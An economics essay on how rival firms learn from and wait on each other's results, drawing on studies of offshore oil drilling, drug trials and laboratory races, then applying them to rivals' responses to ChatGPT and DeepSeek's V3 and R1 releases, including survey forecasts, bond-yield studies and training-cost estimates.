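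Suppose two companies own neighbouring tracts, and either both tracts hold oil or neither does, with equal probability. Drilling earns $30 million if there is oil and loses $10 million if there isn't, so a company that drills now expects to earn $10 million. If its neighbour drills first, it can look at the result and drill only if there is oil, which is worth $15 million on average. Each company would rather go second, but money is worth 2% less a quarter later, so waiting has a cost. Hendricks and Porter, in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, model this situation as a war of attrition, in which each side hopes that the other will give in first. A company is indifferent between drilling and waiting if the chance *q* that its neighbour drills this quarter satisfies

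10 = 0.98 × (15*q* + 10(1 − *q*)),

which gives *q* ≈ 4%. In equilibrium, each company drills with this probability every quarter until one of them has drilled. About one pair in five reaches the last quarter of the lease without a well, and then both companies drill at once.

Drilling in the Gulf followed a similar pattern. Among tracts sold between 1954 and 1980, the rate at which companies began to explore those still unexplored fell over most of the lease, then rose steeply just before it ran out. A late rush could have other causes, such as companies waiting for a higher oil price, but prices were almost constant for most of the period. The pattern was the same in areas with ten or fewer tracts as in areas with more than twenty. If companies had coordinated their drilling, they would have finished sooner in the smaller areas.

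Hendricks and Porter also found that the amount a company had bid for a tract predicted quite well whether it would drill early in the lease. Later in the lease, results from nearby wells became more important. They found some evidence that companies delayed drilling less in areas where their holdings were unequal, which fits the theory that unequal players settle more easily who should go first.

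The delay is easier to attribute to learning here than in most industries because the companies hardly compete in other ways. Each has the sole right to drill its tract, and a neighbour's discovery has little effect on the price of oil. The main exception is a reservoir that lies under two tracts, where one company's pumping leaves less for the other. *Do Firms Interact Strategically?* (Lin, 2019) therefore distinguishes this extraction externality from the information externality. A shared reservoir gives companies a reason to hurry, so it can't explain why they waited.

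Companies could in principle avoid the problem by paying each other for information. In their theoretical study *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency*, Hendricks and Kovenock (1989) find that firms tend to drill too little if they think an area is unlikely to hold much oil, and too much if they think it is likely to. Bargaining can correct drilling too little but not drilling too much, because firms have a reason to hide what they privately know.

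### What waiting cost in the North Sea

*Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) estimated what free-riding cost oil companies in the northern British North Sea between 1964 and 1990. The government licensed the seabed there in blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres. Roughly one exploration well in five found oil. The chances of success on adjacent blocks had a correlation of 0.47, but a well three blocks away revealed almost nothing about a block's chances.

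British rules make it easier to separate learning from competition. If a reservoir crosses a boundary, the companies on both sides share the profit, so neither has to race the other to pump it out. A company could keep its well results confidential for about five years. Each company therefore knew all its own results but only some of its rivals', so researchers can compare how it reacted to its own results with how it reacted to its rivals'.

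Hodgson found that a company drilled more on a given block after successful wells nearby and less after dry ones, whoever had drilled them. Companies responded 20% to 50% as strongly to a rival's well as to their own. Using a fuller model of drilling decisions, Hodgson estimated that a company had a 64% chance of learning a rival's result before its official release. Companies could learn results early by trading data or through leaks via contractors and shared investors.

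There are also signs of free-riding. A company drilled more on a block if it held more of the surrounding area, and so would benefit most from what the well revealed. This could be because companies collected licences in places they considered promising. But they also drilled less after the government licensed more of the nearby blocks to other companies, as we would expect if they were waiting for those companies' results.

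Hodgson measured the cost by simulating the industry under different conditions. Without any incentive to wait for rivals' results, companies would have explored about a year and a half earlier, and the industry's total surplus would have been 52% higher. If companies had instead seen every result immediately but been no more inclined to wait, they would have drilled fewer wells in barren areas, and surplus would have been 24% higher.

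Publishing well results immediately gives companies more reason to wait but also helps them avoid each other's dry holes. In the simulations, it raised surplus by 28%, more than any other confidentiality period tried. Extending confidentiality to seven and a half years also raised surplus compared with the actual rule, because companies had less to wait for. Giving each company a cluster of adjacent blocks raised surplus by 4%. These percentages depend on Hodgson's assumptions about how companies form beliefs and predict each other's drilling, so they are less certain than the finding that companies respond to rivals' wells.

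### When a rival's drug fails

A drug company can learn from a rival's failure, but it may also gain a larger share of the market. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) separated these effects by classifying drugs by both disease and biological mechanism. If a rival's failed drug targeted the same disease through a different mechanism, the company has one fewer competitor but has learned little about its own drug. If the failed drug used the same mechanism against a different disease, the company has learned something but its market is unchanged.

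Krieger followed 10,639 projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014, counting each drug for each disease as a separate project. These trials are usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. Companies abandoned about 1.2% of the projects in an average quarter. The table shows how this rate changed in the six months after a rival's failure, compared with the rate for projects of the same age and for the same disease without such recent news.

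| Rival's failed drug | Change in the rate of giving up |
|---|---|
| Same disease, different mechanism | About zero |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% |
| Same disease, same mechanism | +109% |

Learning therefore outweighed the benefit of weaker competition. But even the largest effect only raises the quarterly rate from about 1.2% to about 2.5%, so most companies carried on after a close rival failed.

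In 2018 Incyte announced the failure of a cancer drug that blocks an enzyme called IDO. Its competitor NewLink Genetics ended a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and gave the failure of Incyte's drug as the reason. Bristol-Myers Squibb closed three trials of another drug of this type.

When few others were working on the same disease, companies did respond to reduced competition, and were less likely to give up after a rival with a different mechanism failed. They also paid less attention to rivals once they had more evidence of their own. Companies with projects in phase III, the final stage of trials, showed no clear reaction to rivals' failures in phase II.

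Two drugs with the same mechanism may have the same flaw, and each company could discover it in its own trial without learning from the other. Krieger found no increase in abandoned projects in the nine months before a rival's announcement, which suggests that companies were responding to the announcement itself. The pattern also held among projects less likely to have failed on their own at that time.

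These results are evidence of learning but not of free-riding. Krieger thinks companies have very little incentive to wait for a rival's results, because a drug's patent protection runs down in the meantime. Companies with many rivals using the same mechanism even seem to have put weaker projects into trials, perhaps because they expected to learn early from those rivals' results when to stop. Krieger roughly calculates that if companies had not learned from each other, they would have run 3.7% more quarters of phase II trials, which would have cost over $2 billion.

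The failures in this study were public, whereas Akcigit and Liu assumed that drug companies hide their dead ends, and both can happen. Of the projects that Krieger could follow for long enough, companies officially abandoned 37% and moved 20% on to phase III. The other 43% had neither outcome within eight years, and some of these were probably unannounced dead ends.

Companies can also build on each other's ideas. In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) linked drug candidates to similar molecules that companies developed later. Novel candidates were more likely to inspire successful successors than minor variations on existing drugs were.

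### Ahead or behind in a visible race

In the oil and drug studies, firms mostly responded to what a rival had found. Laboratory races can show how people respond to a rival's position. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, a 2025 study from the Canadian research centre CIRANO, describes races between two anonymous players who know the rules and each other's progress. Players invested most when they were tied, less when they were ahead and least when they were behind, as Grossman and Shapiro had predicted for a two-stage race. Players came closer to equilibrium as they gained experience. They also invested more after a round in which knowledge had spilled over between them.

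Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied whether being behind makes people less careful. In each round, two players each chose between a safe action, which moved them one step forward, and an unsafe one, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback, and the chance of one rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

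Before the experiment, the two researchers predicted that players would choose differently when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The most consistent pattern was that players responded to each other. The odds of a player choosing the unsafe action were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one.

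The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one version of the full analysis, each step of a player's lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%, a result that was barely statistically significant. In the other version, the reduction was 21% and could easily have been chance. Both figures apply only when both players had just chosen the safe action. When only the player in question had just chosen the unsafe one, a larger lead slightly raised the estimated odds. The researchers found this pattern after their own predictions had failed, so someone would need to repeat the experiment before we could rely on it.

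Followers faced different choices in the two experiments, which may explain why they invested less in one and took more risks in the other. In the patent race, a follower who invested more was spending money on a prize it would probably lose. In the AI race, the faster, unsafe action paid more immediately, and its risk mattered only to players who won or tied. A player who was behind had less reason to worry about that risk, and might have chosen the unsafe action as much from calculation as from fear of losing.

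Neither experiment varied players' beliefs about whether the project was feasible. The experimenters told players how the race worked, so a rival's lead could not persuade them that progress was easier than they had thought. The results therefore show how players react to being behind, but they do not test the effect Choi described, in which a rival's success encourages the follower. An experimenter could test for it by telling players the hazard rate in one version of the race and withholding it in another, then comparing how followers respond when the rival completes the first stage.

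### How far the evidence carries over to AI

To repeat Krieger's study with AI companies, a researcher would need to observe all their projects, know promptly when one had failed, and measure how closely any two were related. AI laboratories rarely publish this information. Krieger also relied on the fact that few other events lead many drug companies to change their plans at once. A new chip or a published training method can reach every AI laboratory at the same time, so two laboratories that change direction in the same month may not be reacting to each other.

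There are also only a handful of companies developing the most advanced AI models, and each surprising release gives us little more than one new observation. Krieger, by contrast, had more than 10,000 projects to compare, and Hendricks and Porter studied a region where the government had sold thousands of tracts. With so few cases in AI, one company's finances or one executive's convictions could account for much of what we see.

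It is also harder to tell whether an AI project has succeeded. Drilling a well shows whether there is oil, but developers can disagree about what a new model's scores prove.

The stakes were also much lower in Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment, where players earned an average of 24 Australian dollars, than in AI development, where leading companies invest billions. Higher costs give a company more reason to let someone else try first, but a larger prize also makes being late riskier. An oil company could wait because nobody else could drill its tract while the lease lasted. A drug company had less time because its patents were running out. An AI developer has no comparable exclusive right, so it may lose customers to a rival while it waits.

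## What did rivals learn from ChatGPT?

OpenAI put ChatGPT on its website on 30 November 2022, free for anyone to try. Five days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a million people had signed up. Google and the Chinese search company Baidu announced their own chatbots within ten weeks of the release, and many other companies followed. These companies look like the follower in Choi's race, which sees a rival pass a stage and concludes that the work is easier than it feared. But the largest of them already had their own language models, so it is not obvious what they still had to learn.

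### What was public before the release

In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published evidence that a language model's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as its developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). In May they described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and could do many tasks after seeing a few examples. Outside developers could soon pay to use it. In early 2022 OpenAI explained how it had trained a model, InstructGPT, to follow instructions. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts, and OpenAI trained the model towards the answers they preferred. When it released ChatGPT, OpenAI said it had used the same methods, with small differences in how it collected the data.

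According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), OpenAI released its first language model openly and its second in stages, but from GPT-3 onwards the company and much of the industry kept their trained models and training procedures secret. Rivals therefore knew the general method but not all the details needed to reproduce it.

Several rivals had already used similar methods. Google presented a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021. Anthropic published a paper on training a chat assistant with human feedback in April 2022, and Meta opened a chatbot to the American public that August. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were not particularly innovative. He worked for a competitor and might have wanted to play ChatGPT down. Jan Leike of OpenAI had less reason to, but he told *MIT Technology Review*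 that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year.

Outside forecasters had also changed their minds before ChatGPT's release. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, the estimated probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose steeply between January and June 2022. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports that the probability rose again after the release and was consistently above 95% by autumn 2023. ChatGPT probably shifted these forecasts further.

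### Feasibility, demand and competition

ChatGPT's release showed rivals that there was demand for such a product, as well as that it was feasible. By one widely reported estimate, from the bank UBS, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Rivals could not have learned the extent of this demand from a research paper. The release also showed that OpenAI was willing to offer the public a product that made mistakes, and could therefore take customers from other companies.

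An illustrative example shows how these kinds of news affect a company that already has the technology. Suppose it is 95% sure that it can build a good chatbot but sees only a 20% chance that many people will want one. A popular chatbot would earn it 100, and building one costs 30. The expected return is 0.95 × 0.2 × 100 = 19, so it doesn't build. A rival's release could then change its situation in several ways:

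| What the release changes | Gain from building | Worth the cost of 30? |
|---|---|---|
| The company is now 99% sure it can build a chatbot | 19.8 | No |
| It now sees an 80% chance of demand | 76 | Yes |
| It sees an 80% chance of demand, but the rival takes half the market | 38 | Yes |
| Its beliefs about feasibility and demand stay the same, but not building would now lose it 20 of existing business | 39 | Yes |

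In the last row, building earns the original 19 and protects business worth 20. An outsider would see the company launch a chatbot in each of the last three cases, even though in the last one the company has learned nothing about feasibility or demand.

News that a chatbot can be built matters more to a newcomer. If a start-up thinks it has only a 40% chance of being able to build one, its expected return before the release is 8. If the release doubles that chance, the return rises to 16, which is still too little. If the release also raises the start-up's estimate of demand to 80%, the return rises to 64. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what each company could already do, what it stood to lose, and what its leaders said.

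### Google's response

In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that ChatGPT had led Google's management to declare a "code red" and that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved several teams onto AI products. Pichai later said he had not issued a code red himself. On 6 February 2023 he announced Bard, a chatbot that Google opened to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

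Google already knew that a chatbot was feasible. It had presented LaMDA 18 months before ChatGPT's release, and Bard initially ran on a smaller version of that model. CNBC reported that when employees asked in December whether Google had missed an opportunity, Jeff Dean, its head of AI, explained why it had held back: a mistake would do more damage to Google's reputation than to a start-up's. Millions of people used ChatGPT even though it made things up, which was evidence about what users would tolerate, and so about demand. Pichai told *Wired* in September 2023 that ChatGPT had shown that the product had a market and that people were ready for the technology.

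Google's incentives changed at the same time. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, added a chatbot to its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023. Google earned most of its money from advertising, much of it on search pages. Even if Pichai had learned nothing about demand, the threat to that income could have been enough reason to launch Bard.

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. In December it released Gemini, a new family of models. These steps committed Google to much more than a chatbot built on an existing model, but they too could have resulted from a changed view of the market or a fear of losing it. Google's response is good evidence that ChatGPT's release changed its plans, but only weakly suggests that Google revised its view of what was technically possible.

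### The response in China

Baidu had been developing language models under the name Ernie since 2019, and in December 2021 it announced one with 260 billion parameters. On 7 February 2023 it confirmed that it would launch a chatbot, Ernie Bot. Its founder, Robin Li, presented the chatbot on 16 March with recorded demonstrations. He admitted that it was not perfect and said that Baidu was releasing it because of market demand. According to press reports, he had told employees in December 2022 that the hardest step was turning such technology into a product that everyone needed. His statements are consistent with a change in beliefs about demand, though he would have been unlikely to say in public that he had doubted Baidu's technology.

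Alibaba and SenseTime presented chatbots in April, and many other companies followed. A Chinese government research institute counted 79 large language models that Chinese organisations had released by May 2023. According to Reuters, 2 dated from 2020, 30 from 2021, 28 from 2022 and 19 from the first months of 2023. About three quarters therefore came too early to be responses to ChatGPT. The pace increased in 2023, but the earlier releases show that many Chinese developers already thought such models worth building.

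Founders who entered the field after ChatGPT's release are more likely to have changed their minds. In February 2023 Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, offered $50 million of his own money to build a Chinese counterpart to OpenAI, although he said he didn't understand the technology. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, started in March. Wang, at least, had no earlier chatbot project to speed up, so his decision is harder to explain unless his beliefs changed. But ChatGPT also made investors more willing to fund such projects, so even a founder who had always believed in them would have found it easier to start one.

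OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so Chinese companies could learn from its popularity without losing customers to it at home. In the models' terms, they received the information externality with little of the payoff externality, which makes their response more informative than Google's. But they still competed with each other, and once Baidu announced its plans, its Chinese rivals had the same reason to hurry that Google had.

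On 13 February the city government of Beijing promised to support companies building models to compete with ChatGPT. On 5 March the science minister, Wang Zhigang, compared the task to football, where everyone knows that the game consists of dribbling and shooting but it is hard to be as good as Messi. He meant that the method was known but Chinese developers might not be able to apply it as well. They had another reason for doubt because the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

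Baidu could not open Ernie Bot to the general public until 31 August 2023, after new rules on generative AI had come into force. Public launch dates in China therefore reflect regulation as much as when a company decided to build a chatbot or finished building it.

### How far researchers' estimates moved

Companies' actions reflect both their beliefs and their incentives, but surveyors can ask people directly what they believe. A few months before ChatGPT's release, and again almost a year after it, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the answers of 738 researchers in summer 2022 with those of 2,778 in October 2023. AI Impacts conducted its most recent survey in December 2024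 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the results.

| Survey | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better | Year by which all occupations have a 50% chance of being fully automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

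The estimate for all tasks had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, and then it moved by 13 years in little more than one. It is easier to see what this means as a hazard rate. If the chance of success were the same every year, a 50% chance within 37 years, the 2022 answer, would imply a rate of 1.9% a year. The 24 years of the 2023 survey would imply 2.9%, and the 18 years of the latest one 3.9%. (The researchers did not give constant rates, so these figures are only a rough conversion.)

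Between the two surveys, OpenAI also released GPT-4, other developers released their own models, public letters about the dangers of AI attracted wide attention, and governments began to discuss regulation. The surveys can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of these other events. The second survey also drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among researchers from the old and new sources.

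The same researchers changed their views of particular tasks much less. Both surveys asked about 32 tasks, such as writing simple computer code or a good school essay. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Most of the tasks already seemed less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. Still, if ChatGPT had mainly shown researchers that specific language tasks were easier than they thought, we might expect a larger change in these dates.

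The answers also depend heavily on the wording. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet in 2023 the forecast dates for the two were almost 70 years apart. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities in fixed years put it 34 years away. These differences make any single date unreliable, but AI Impacts mixed the two kinds of question in both surveys, so the wording doesn't explain why the answers changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. That doesn't explain the change either, because it would distort every edition in much the same way.

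A bigger problem with using these surveys as evidence about rivals is that AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published, and leading AI companies now publish less in the places it draws on. For the latest survey, it sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio reports that researchers at those companies were probably underrepresented among the respondents. The people who decided how Google or Baidu would respond to ChatGPT may have held quite different views from the average respondent.

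### What investors made of it

*Generative AI and Firm Values*, by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, compares American companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. After ChatGPT's release, shares in the more exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in the less exposed ones. Because share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, investors evidently took the release as news about which companies could use the technology. The returns don't show whether investors had previously doubted that the technology was feasible or that businesses would adopt it.

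Share prices at the two search companies moved sharply on news about their own chatbots. On 8 February 2023, after an advertisement showed Bard making a factual error, shares in Google's parent company Alphabet fell by almost 8%. The American market fell by about 1% that day, so most of the drop was an abnormal return, meaning the part of a price change that general market movements do not explain. In Hong Kong, Baidu's shares rose by about 15% when it confirmed its plans for Ernie Bot. They fell by more than 6% on the day Baidu presented the chatbot, and recovered the next day. Investors already knew that a chatbot could be built, so they were apparently judging who would win the market.

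Andrews and Farboodi looked instead at US government bonds, whose prices depend on expectations about the whole economy. They studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model, beginning with ChatGPT. If investors expect AI to make everyone much richer, they have less reason to save for the future, so bond yields (the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price) should rise. Yields should also rise if investors fear AI will kill them, since savings would then be useless.

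In fact, yields fell. For some bonds they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least six weeks after the release. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the models. If release dates were random within each year and unrelated to yields, changes this large within 15 trading days on either side of a release would occur about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds. For 30 trading days on either side, the figure is 13%, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

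Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how a Metaculus forecast of when general AI would arrive changed. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected it sooner, but did not clearly change around the other 13. The estimated chance of human-level AI before 2040 also rose slightly, on average, around those 13, so they may not have been bad news in every respect. Neither the S&P 500 nor shares of the chip maker Nvidia showed a sustained reaction to either group.

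There are several competing explanations. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, this adds up to 1.5 or 2.9 points respectively, which they find surprisingly large. An earlier version of their paper, which covered 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, implied effects about twice as large per release.

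Other economists have suggested ways that yields could fall even as investors become more optimistic about growth. The gains from AI might go mainly to people who own shares, leaving those who buy safe bonds worse off. Wealthy people might save much of what they gain, bidding up the price of bonds. Faster growth could also make it easier for the US government to repay its debts. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this last idea, since the cost of insuring against a US default did not follow the same pattern.

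Björkegren repeated the study with 47 models, 23 of them open-weight (anyone can download the trained parameters). Yields fell around the closed releases but rose around the open-weight ones, and the overall effect was close to zero. He found no meaningful difference between releases after which the Metaculus forecast moved one way and those after which it moved the other. Open and closed models of similar design should have pushed yields in the same direction if yields depended only on how fast investors thought AI was advancing. Investors may care more about who will profit from AI, though Björkegren warns that the releases are few and that something else may have moved yields on those dates.

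The bond studies are at best indirect evidence of what rivals learned from ChatGPT. They suggest that investors pay attention to model releases, but ChatGPT is only one of the 30 dates, and the studies reflect the beliefs of bond buyers rather than rival laboratories. The dates are also debatable, since Andrews and Farboodi count Bard from its announcement, six weeks before the public could use it.

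### Were they followers in Choi's sense?

In Choi's model, the follower is unsure how hard the work is but knows that it faces the same hazard rate as the leader. A newcomer in early 2023 may have been in roughly this position. Google was not, because it had passed the technical stage before ChatGPT appeared. It lacked evidence about the market, which the firms in Choi's model are never unsure about.

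The assumption of a common hazard rate also fits badly. Without a full account of how ChatGPT was made, rivals could not tell how much of the result came from published methods and how much from things only OpenAI had. Smaller developers may have gained more from Meta, which announced its model Llama on 24 February 2023 and shared the code and details of its training. Someone leaked the trained model to the public within ten days.

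Finally, ChatGPT made OpenAI's lead look smaller than it was. OpenAI had finished training an early version of GPT-4, a much more capable model, in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. Rivals who hurried to match ChatGPT that winter were trying to catch up with a company that already had a stronger, unreleased model. When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it disclosed neither the model's size nor how it had trained it, citing competition as well as safety.

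Adding a third stage to the earlier two-stage race shows what this does to a follower. As before, a stage takes either two or twenty years on average, and the follower initially gives the faster rate a 10% chance. Its position is worth 0.064 at the start. When it sees its rival pass the first stage, it becomes more optimistic about the rate, and its position seems to be worth 0.130. If it then learns that the rival has already passed the second stage too, it becomes 92% sure of the faster rate, but its position is worth only 0.087. That is still more than at the start, but the follower overestimated its position by about half while the second success was hidden.

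## What did DeepSeek's 2025 releases show, and who changed their mind?

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, was much more open than OpenAI. It let anyone download its models and published long accounts of how it had made them. Rivals and investors therefore had more evidence than they did after ChatGPT's release, but they still disagreed about what it showed.

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in late December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. On 26 January DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. The next day shares in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, fell 17%. Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day.

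### What the $5.6 million covered

The best-known claim about DeepSeek was that V3 had cost about $5.6 million to train, a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. Mercer, Spillard and Martin's *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated it two weeks after R1's release.

The $5.6 million comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted the hours that its Nvidia H800 chips had worked and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

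2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million.

About 96% of those hours went into the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek said the figure left out its earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries.

Many people later cited this figure as the cost of R1, but turning V3 into R1 cost much less. The peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1*, published in September 2025, lists 512 chips running for about 198 hours and then about 80 hours, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. At $2 per chip-hour, the total is about $295,000.

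DeepSeek as a company had spent far more than the cost of V3's final training run. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who heads the competitor Anthropic, cited reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion, though he could not confirm them. If the reports were right, the final run used about 4% of DeepSeek's chips for less than two months. A rival can start from the cost of that run when budgeting to copy the published design, but would also have to pay for research to find the next one.

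The gap in training cost between V3 and other models is also smaller than it looks. Stanford's AI Index put the cost of training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at $170 million, 30 times the figure for V3. But Llama used 30.84 million chip-hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), only 11 times as many as V3. At $2 an hour, Llama would have cost $62 million, so much of the apparent gap comes from using different prices per chip-hour.

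Most of the remaining factor of 11 follows from V3's design. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every word or part of a word it processes. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, about an eleventh as many as Llama. The two models learned from similar amounts of text.

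*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3 and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek had reported. This makes the reported figure plausible for a model of this design. But the figure depends on how much text DeepSeek used, and Amodei points out that outsiders can check a model's size but not the amount of training text.

### Four claims in one piece of news

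People drew at least four conclusions from V3 and R1, some with better evidence than others. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Claim | Strength of the evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other laboratories can reproduce reasoning models | Very strong | R1 came close to o1, and DeepSeek published both the model and the method |
| Training a frontier model is cheap | Weak | The figure covered one training run, and costs were already falling quickly |
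| Chinese laboratories are close behind | Strong for early 2025 | Anyone could test the models, but American companies had better ones in preparation |
| Export controls do not bind | Very weak | DeepSeek had many chips, and the controls did not aim to stop a purchase of that size |

The best evidence that others could reproduce reasoning came from R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek made on the way to R1. DeepSeek gave V3's base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic and had it write 16 answers to each. A program checked the final answers and rewarded the correct ones. DeepSeek then scored each answer against the others in its group:

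score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. A correct answer scores 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. The training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. (R1-Zero also earned a reward for laying out its answers properly.)

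DeepSeek did not show R1-Zero any worked examples of reasoning in this stage, yet the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added some examples and further rounds of training when it trained R1.

DeepSeek produced a reasoning model four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and Moonshot presented Kimi k1.5 at almost the same time. DeepSeek would have been very unlikely to succeed so soon if reasoning models had depended on something only OpenAI had. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, so his statement is good evidence that the two companies had used similar methods.

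R1 would be weaker evidence if DeepSeek had relied on distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek denied R1's success had depended on this. OpenAI also hid o1's intermediate steps from users, so a rival could not simply have copied them. A laboratory needed a strong model to start from, and Amodei thought any company with one could now build a reasoning model. DeepSeek gave companies without a strong model a starting point by publishing V3.

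The evidence that Chinese laboratories were close behind was also strong, because outsiders could run the models themselves. Amodei estimated that V3 nearly matched the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older. The four months between o1's preview and R1 make the gap look smaller than it was, since OpenAI had already announced a much stronger model, o3, in December 2024. Still, Sam Altman said on 31 January that OpenAI would have less of a lead than in previous years.

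Amodei expected the gap in reasoning to widen again. Companies had only just begun to spend money on this kind of training, so going from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains. Once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions, he argued, few others would keep up. That had not happened by July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third in a widely used ranking of AI models. (Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling its models, which would make K3 a less independent achievement.)

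V3 and R1 showed very little about whether export controls were binding. We would expect Chinese engineers to work hard at using fewer chips if the controls were binding, but a company would save money by using fewer chips even if they were not. An efficient model was therefore about equally likely in both cases.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips, not a lack of money. This suggests that US export controls did restrict the company. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to be more efficient.

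Amodei disagreed because he thought DeepSeek did not have far fewer chips than American laboratories, so scarcity could not have been the main reason for its efficiency. He said the export controls had always been meant to keep China from getting millions of chips, not to keep one company from getting tens of thousands. R1's release could not show whether the controls would achieve that, because training R1 did not require millions of chips.

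### A Sputnik moment or a point on the trend?

On 26 January the American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that surprised the American public in 1957. Amodei replied a few days later that V3 was "on-trend at best". Both had interests at stake, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups and Amodei was arguing for stricter export controls.

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's V3 should have been about eight times cheaper to train than the American models people compared it with, even if nothing unusual had happened. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling by a factor of about four each year, and DeepSeek had trained V3 about a year after those models. He also judged V3 to be worse than them, by an amount that would halve the cost again.

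Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the comparison. If the cost was $30 million, then V3 was 5.4 times cheaper. Whether this is a surprise depends on the two guesses:

| Yearly fall in cost | Allowance for V3's lower quality | Saving we should have expected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 4 times | None | 4 times |
| 1.68 times | 2 times | 3.4 times |
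| 1.68 times | None | 1.7 times |

The rate of 1.68 comes from a 2020 paper by Amodei's team and covers only better algorithms. He believed that progress had sped up since then. DeepSeek claimed that V3 performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, there would be no reason for the quality allowance. V3 is cheaper than expected in every row but the first, so Amodei's conclusion holds only if both of his guesses are roughly right.

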